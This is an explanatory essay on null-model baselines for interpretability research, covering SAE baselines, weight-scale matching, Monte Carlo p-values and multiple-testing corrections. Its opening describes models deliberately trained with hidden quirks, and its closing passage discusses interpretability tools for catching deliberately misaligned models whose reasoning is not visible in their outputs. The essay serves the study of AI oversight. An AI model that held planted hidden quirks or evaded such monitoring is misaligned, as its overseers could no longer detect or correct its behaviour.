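Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known quirk and check whether interpretability methods can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 such models with three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

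A language model judged whether each method's output matched the quirk. Such a judge can give scores that are too high, and fine-tuning may leave similar traces whatever the quirk is. To estimate a noise floor, the researchers also had the judge for one quirk score models trained on another. This baseline holds the judge, the method and the general effects of fine-tuning fixed, and removes only the match between model and quirk.

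For activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, the floor was at most 6.4% in layer 7 and zero in layer 14. Most of the false matches in layer 7 came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. For SAEs, the score was the share of latents with labels related to the quirk, among those whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. The floor was high compared with these scores. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of twelve models scored above its floor, at 0.062 against 0.057. The best Italian food model scored 0.070, but its floor was 0.075.

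Even the one success is doubtful, because each floor came from only seven control scores. Szablewski and colleagues note that some floors were higher than all seven scores and others were lower than several. They also tried prompts related to the quirk, such as questions about food. When they didn't subtract the original model's activity, even the original model scored above the floor. Food prompts can activate food latents in any model, so the original model is the better baseline for this test.

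The researchers also retrained the cake models with the training data in different orders. Scores varied much less between these runs than between training methods, which suggests that the differences between methods are not just run-to-run noise. But most methods found little in the cake models, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

### Null models that are too weak or too strong

A null model is too weak if almost any real data would beat it. For example, Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh noise. Such a model is most informative when the real score doesn't beat it, because stricter tests are then unnecessary.

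A null model is too strong if it contains the structure in question. Suppose a network learns to separate French from English, so that the activations for the two languages lie around +3 and −3 along one direction, with a variance of 1 within each language. The total variance along this direction is 10. Gaussian noise with matched covariance has the same variance there, so PCA finds the same first component, with the same explained variance, in the activations and the noise. Because the null model includes the learned direction, a researcher who looks only at variance would wrongly conclude that there is nothing to explain.

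A measure of clustering would solve this problem, because the real activations form two separate groups along the direction while the matched noise forms a single bell curve. In general, a statistic that depends only on properties the null model preserves cannot distinguish the real data from the null.

Trained embeddings can similarly make a null model too strong, as in the test of whether Pythia had learned geography. An early checkpoint is too strong a null model for anything the network learns quickly. For example, universal neurons appear early in training, so comparing a finished model with a checkpoint saved after they appear could suggest that training contributed little to them.

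Running several null models helps if they differ by one property at a time. For the SAE errors, matching the covariance removed most of the apparent abnormality, so the uneven variance of activations is the likely cause. A comparison with isotropic noise alone could not have identified this cause, however large the gap.

### Is a random network with the wrong weight scale a fair comparison?

The size of a random network's weights can determine what an SAE finds in it. In a typical transformer, each layer rescales its input to a standard size and adds its output to the running total. Suppose that a token's embedding has length 1 and that each of 24 random layers adds a vector at right angles to everything before it. The embedding makes up 81% of the final squared length if these vectors have length 0.1, but only 4% if they have length 1.

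Two random networks with the same architecture can give different baselines. If the weights are small, the activations are little more than embeddings, so an SAE will easily find single-token latents. If the weights are larger, these latents are harder to recover unless the layers preserve the token's identity.

The network's original starting weights are a fair null model for the claim that training as a whole changed the score. Testing the claim that the network learned a particular structure requires random weights with the same scale as the trained weights.

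Matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix, as Heap and colleagues did, removes the most obvious mismatch but does not match how much the matrix stretches different directions. A random matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and entries of variance 1/1,000 stretches no direction by more than a factor of about 2. A matrix with the same sum of squared entries could stretch one direction by a factor of about 32 and erase every direction perpendicular to it. Trained matrices lie between these extremes, so they can concentrate variance more than their random counterparts do.

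A closer match would keep each matrix's singular values and randomise only the directions they apply to. This would still disrupt the coordination between layers, which most claims about learned computation concern. But training also shapes the singular values, so this null model is too strong for testing whether training concentrates activity in a few directions. The version matched only for mean and variance is better for that claim.

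The weights matter here only through their effect on the activations, so researchers can check how well the random network matches the trained one by comparing the lengths and covariances of their activations at each layer. If these differ substantially, a gap in SAE scores may reflect that difference rather than learned features.

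## How should a test against a null model be run?

A researcher should choose the claim, the score and the null model before seeing any results, then run the same analysis on the real network and on many random draws from the null model. The main result is how far the real score exceeds the null scores, and a p-value shows whether chance could explain the gap. Such tests often go wrong because the real network gets an advantage that the null draws don't, or because the researcher tests thousands of latents without correcting for the number of tests.

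Suppose the claim is that training gave a layer latents for patterns that cover many different tokens, as the results of Heap and colleagues suggest. A test could run as follows:

1. State the claim so that it can fail. Here, more latents in the trained network than in random ones have both a token entropy above 3 bits and a detection score above 0.8.
2. Choose the test statistic, in this case the share of latents that meet both conditions.
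3. Choose the null model, for example networks with random weights at the trained scale.
4. Train one SAE on the trained network and one on each of 20 random networks, with the same size, text and settings, and score them all in the same way.
5. Report the trained network's share, the 20 random shares and the p-value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which null model they chose. Researchers who try several should report them all, including any that the real network did not outperform.

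### Choosing the score before seeing the outputs

Choosing a score after the experiment can reverse the result. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding SAE decoder directions to its activations or subtracting them. When they subtracted three directions at once, the model wrote some recipes and instructions as templates filled with codes such as "Vc. 100+". For comparison, they pushed the activations about equally far in 50 random directions.

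A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs for the three SAE directions (10%) and 6 of 2,400 for the random ones (0.25%). But a standard detector for broken or repetitive text flagged 4.2% for the SAE directions and 8.5% for the random ones. The code detector looks for strings that the three SAE directions had produced, so the researchers probably wrote it after seeing those outputs. Random directions may damage text in other ways that this detector would miss. A fairer comparison would also use a detector for each random direction, based on that direction's outputs, and apply all the detectors to new outputs.

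### Repeating the whole analysis on every draw

An adaptive method fits its components to the data, so the test has to repeat that fitting on each null dataset. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, a search found a direction along which the two halves of a set of 100 random points landed on −1 and +1. Suppose a researcher generates 20 new sets of random points and measures the gap between the two halves along that same direction. The new gaps are close to zero, so the original gap of 2 exceeds all 20 and looks significant. If the researcher instead repeats the search on each new set, every gap is 2 and the p-value is 1.

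The same error occurs when someone fits an SAE to a trained network and applies it to a random network without retraining the SAE. The SAE's directions do not fit the random network's activations, so the trained network scores much better. The repeated analysis should also include any other choice made by looking at the results, such as picking the best layer, seed or sparsity level.

If a null model shuffles labels that the SAE never saw, the researcher doesn't need to train a new SAE. They can repeat only the steps that use the labels, such as selecting latents and training a probe.

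### Scoring descriptions on new text

A written description of a latent is also fitted to data. If a latent is active on 15 passages that have nothing in common, a description that lists their topics would perfectly predict its activity on those passages but be useless for any other text. The description should therefore be tested on new passages, preferably from different documents.

Korznikov and colleagues showed a language model up to 15 of the sequences that activated a latent most strongly and asked it to describe the latent. They then tested the description on 100 sequences, 50 that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. Including weak activations is sensible because a description of the strongest examples may not fit the rest. But the random sequences make the test rather easy. A latent that responds only to liability clauses could pass with the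 description "legal text", since few random sequences are legal. Adding legal passages that do not activate the latent would show that this description is too broad.

A researcher who picks the best of 200 latents by test score needs another set of new text to estimate that latent's score fairly.

### The p-value

With B draws from the null model, the Monte Carlo p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

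If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is one more draw, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. The chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1), the chance that it comes first or second is 2/(B + 1), and so on. Each added 1 counts the real score as a member of this group. For shuffled data, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives an equivalent reason, that the original order is one of the possible orders.

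Many programs compute the p-value as b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of null draws and b is the number of null scores at least as high as the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a cut-off of 0.05, a result counts as significant under b/B if at most one null score is as high as the real one, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases (9.5%). Under the correct formula, the real score must be higher than all 20 null scores, which happens by chance in 1 of 21 cases (4.8%).

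The formula is valid for any number of draws, but with 20 draws the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A single null score that matches or beats the real one then makes the result non-significant at the 0.05 level. With 99 draws, up to four null scores can do so without pushing the p-value above 0.05, so the test can detect smaller effects.

### Reporting the size of the gap

With 100 draws, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, so Pythia's lead of 25 standard deviations in the geography test gets the same p-value as a much smaller lead would.

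A report should give the real score, the average null score and the difference in the original units, with a confidence interval. Comparing the difference with the largest possible improvement over the null can also help. In Lan and colleagues' comparison, explained variance was 0.75 for the trained network and 0.71 for the random one. The difference of 0.04 is 14% of the 0.29 by which a perfect SAE would have beaten the random baseline.

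The full distribution of scores across latents is more informative than the mean, which can hide latents that score at chance. For example, if every latent in one SAE has a detection score of 0.8, while in another 60% score 1 and 40% score 0.5 (chance level), both SAEs have a mean of 0.8.

Comparing distributions also shows how far to trust a single high score. Suppose 45% of the latents in a trained network score above 0.7, compared with 30% in random networks. The 15-point difference means training probably changed something. But a latent that scores above 0.7 is still weak evidence of learning, because a random network would produce two thirds as many such latents.

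### Testing thousands of latents

A researcher who tests each latent for significance has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by that number, which for 16,384 latents gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The Monte Carlo formula gives a p-value that low only with at least about 328,000 draws. If every draw required training a new SAE for 12 hours on one GPU, the test would take that GPU almost 450 years.

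Leaving out the ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value does not solve the problem, because p-values can then be zero even when there is no effect. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, in which about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. No correction can remove these false positives, since zero is below every cut-off. With 16,384 noise latents and 100 draws, about 160 latents would have a p-value of zero.

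Another problem arises when each draw has its own SAE. Latent 512 in one SAE does not correspond to latent 512 in another, so the latent has no list of null scores. There are several ways to deal with these problems.

**A test on the maximum.** For each draw, the researcher records only the highest score of any latent. A real latent passes if few of these maxima reach its score:

adjusted p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as high as the latent's score) / (B + 1)

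Each null maximum is already taken over thousands of latents, so no further correction for multiple comparisons is needed, and 20 draws can be enough.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used such a test to look for latents that were more active when Qwen answered introspective questions with philosophical vocabulary than when it explained practical tasks. They randomly shuffled the answers' group labels 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference in average activity among about 32,000 latents. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them were between 0.60 and 3.34. With the real labels, the maximum was 31.55, larger than in any of the shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201 (just under 0.005).

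The latent with this maximum was not the one they mainly studied. That one had a difference of 11.87, which is also far above the usual range of the null maxima. However, the null model was easy to beat because it shuffled answers individually, which destroys the resemblance between answers to the same question. Shuffling whole questions would be stricter. Latents that detect single words like "consciousness" could also pass the test, so passing is not evidence that training created these latents.

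The maximum is a poor choice for scores with a ceiling. A random network has many single-token latents that are easy to describe. If at least one of them gets a perfect detection score in most draws, no latent in the trained network can pass the test.

**Controlling the false discovery rate.** The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass. Accepting a rate of 10% is much less strict than trying to avoid even one error. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is at most:

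rank × accepted rate / number of latents

The last latent in the ranking whose p-value is at or below the cut-off for its rank passes, and so do all the latents ranked above it. If 1,000 of 16,384 latents have strong effects, the cut-off at rank 1,000 is 0.0061, and 163 draws from the null are enough to produce a p-value that low. If only 10 have strong effects, the test needs about 16,000 draws.

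*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but contain no information about the labels beyond what the originals provide. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M and trained one classifier on these latents and their copies to predict the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. Each latent's score was the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight.

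For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, this score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false positives. At a target rate of 10%, 129 latents passed with scores of at least 0.158, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The method needs only one set of copies, but its guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar treated them as normally distributed, although SAE latents are often exactly zero and one of the selected latents was active on only 5% of the inputs. The true error rate may therefore differ from 10%. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of the latents as noise, but a latent can fail the test because its effect is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training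 data, so it doesn't show how well the selected latents would predict new reviews.

**Pooling the null scores.** The researcher can also combine the scores of all latents from all draws. Twenty SAEs with 16,384 latents each provide 327,680 null scores, just enough for the Bonferroni cut-off. This works only if all latents have the same score distribution under the null hypothesis.

Rare latents will often violate this assumption because their scores are based on fewer examples and vary more. Suppose that all null scores are normally distributed around zero, but 10% of the latents have twice the standard deviation of the rest. At a pooled cut-off of 0.001, the noisy latents pass about 1% of the time, ten times too often, while the others almost never pass. Pooling only latents with similar activation frequencies reduces this problem. The 327,680 scores also come from just 20 networks, so they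 contain little information about how much random networks differ.

### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, for example, the SAE with nearly frozen decoder directions scored 0.008 higher than the fully trained one, with three seeds each. Given the variation between seeds, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to +0.09. The nearly frozen SAE could be clearly worse or clearly better, since the trained SAE beats an edit that does nothing by only 0.22.

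An equivalence test can provide evidence that a difference is small. The researcher decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.05 in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that range, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that the methods are equivalent. Here the interval is too wide to show this. If the true difference were zero and the variation between seeds stayed the same, the researchers would need about 15 runs of each SAE for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

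Pairing the runs may reduce this number. If a trained SAE and its baseline share a seed and the order of their training data, some of the random variation affects both and cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

### What the tests cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null tests need not take much compute, because some null models require at most one pass of the text through the network. This is true for probes and other methods that are quick to fit. For SAEs, refitting the decomposition takes the most compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE.

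| Null model | Work for each draw | Cost of 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, same SAE | Select latents and train the probe again | Low, since all draws use the same stored activations |
| Rotated axes, for claims about neurons | Multiply the activations by a random rotation and score them again | Low |
| Random network, for a probe | Run the text through the network and train the probe again | Moderate |
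| Random decoder directions | Train the rest of the SAE | About 240 GPU-hours |
| Random network, for an SAE | Compute new activations and train an SAE | About 240 GPU-hours |

A null model should match the claim being tested, even if another would take less compute. Rotating the activations, for example, takes little compute but preserves the distances and angles between them, so an SAE trained on the rotated activations should reconstruct them about as well as one trained on the originals reconstructs the originals.

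Automated descriptions add to the work. Testing 200 latents on 100 sequences each requires 20,000 judgements per SAE, or 420,000 for one real SAE and 20 null ones.

Researchers can save money by running the comparison with smaller SAEs or less text, provided they reduce the real SAE in the same way. They can also stop early. If they plan 20 draws with a cut-off of 0.05, one null score as high as the real one already rules out a significant result.

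Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing each new type of SAE with at least three partly random baselines, trained on the same data and scored on the same metrics, with several seeds where feasible. With three seeds, the new SAE and its baselines take about 144 GPU-hours at the scale the paper used. Three seeds can reveal large gaps, but they are too few for a Monte Carlo p-value below 0.05.

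### Objections to null testing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that exploratory work needs no test, because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses, not confirm them. Someone who browses latents for ideas doesn't need a p-value, but a claim based on those ideas needs new data and a decision rule fixed in advance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study shows how strict a pre-registered rule can be. They found a direction in Qwen that, when strengthened, replaced the model's usual statements about being an AI with a contemplative voice. They then applied their pre-registered rule for such switches to 50 latents. The rule identified no further convincing case, and their original example did not meet it either. That example may still be real, because one condition of the rule penalises text to which the unmodified model assigns low probability, and a genuine change of voice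 can also produce such text.

Others expect better methods to remove the problem. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are understandable, and that they looked confusing because of fixable flaws in older networks and weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% were easy to interpret.

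If this is right, researchers can avoid some of the trouble with fitted components, because neurons are already part of the network. They still have to fit descriptions to the neurons, and a description can look good by chance or because the neuron tracks a single word. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes random-direction baselines. Better methods may well beat their null models by more, but researchers have to run the comparison to show it.

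The most serious objection is that interpretability tools should be judged by their usefulness. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. On this view, a tool that catches a misbehaving model is valuable even if it would also find neat components in a random network.

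The objection is correct that a random network is the wrong null model for a claim about usefulness, because a latent for a single word may help to detect a dangerous request whether or not training created it. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a benchmark for usefulness can also mislead if it has no baseline or estimate of uncertainty. The test should compare results on the same task with the tool and without it, or with a tool that needs fewer resources.

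Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made such a comparison in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. AI agents that were given this tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than the baselines.

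An even stricter control would give the agents descriptions of unrelated activations. Suppose agents find the hidden problem in 50% of cases without descriptions, 58% with unrelated descriptions and 60% with the real ones. The tool would be useful, but only 2 of the 10 percentage points it adds would come from information about the activations under investigation.
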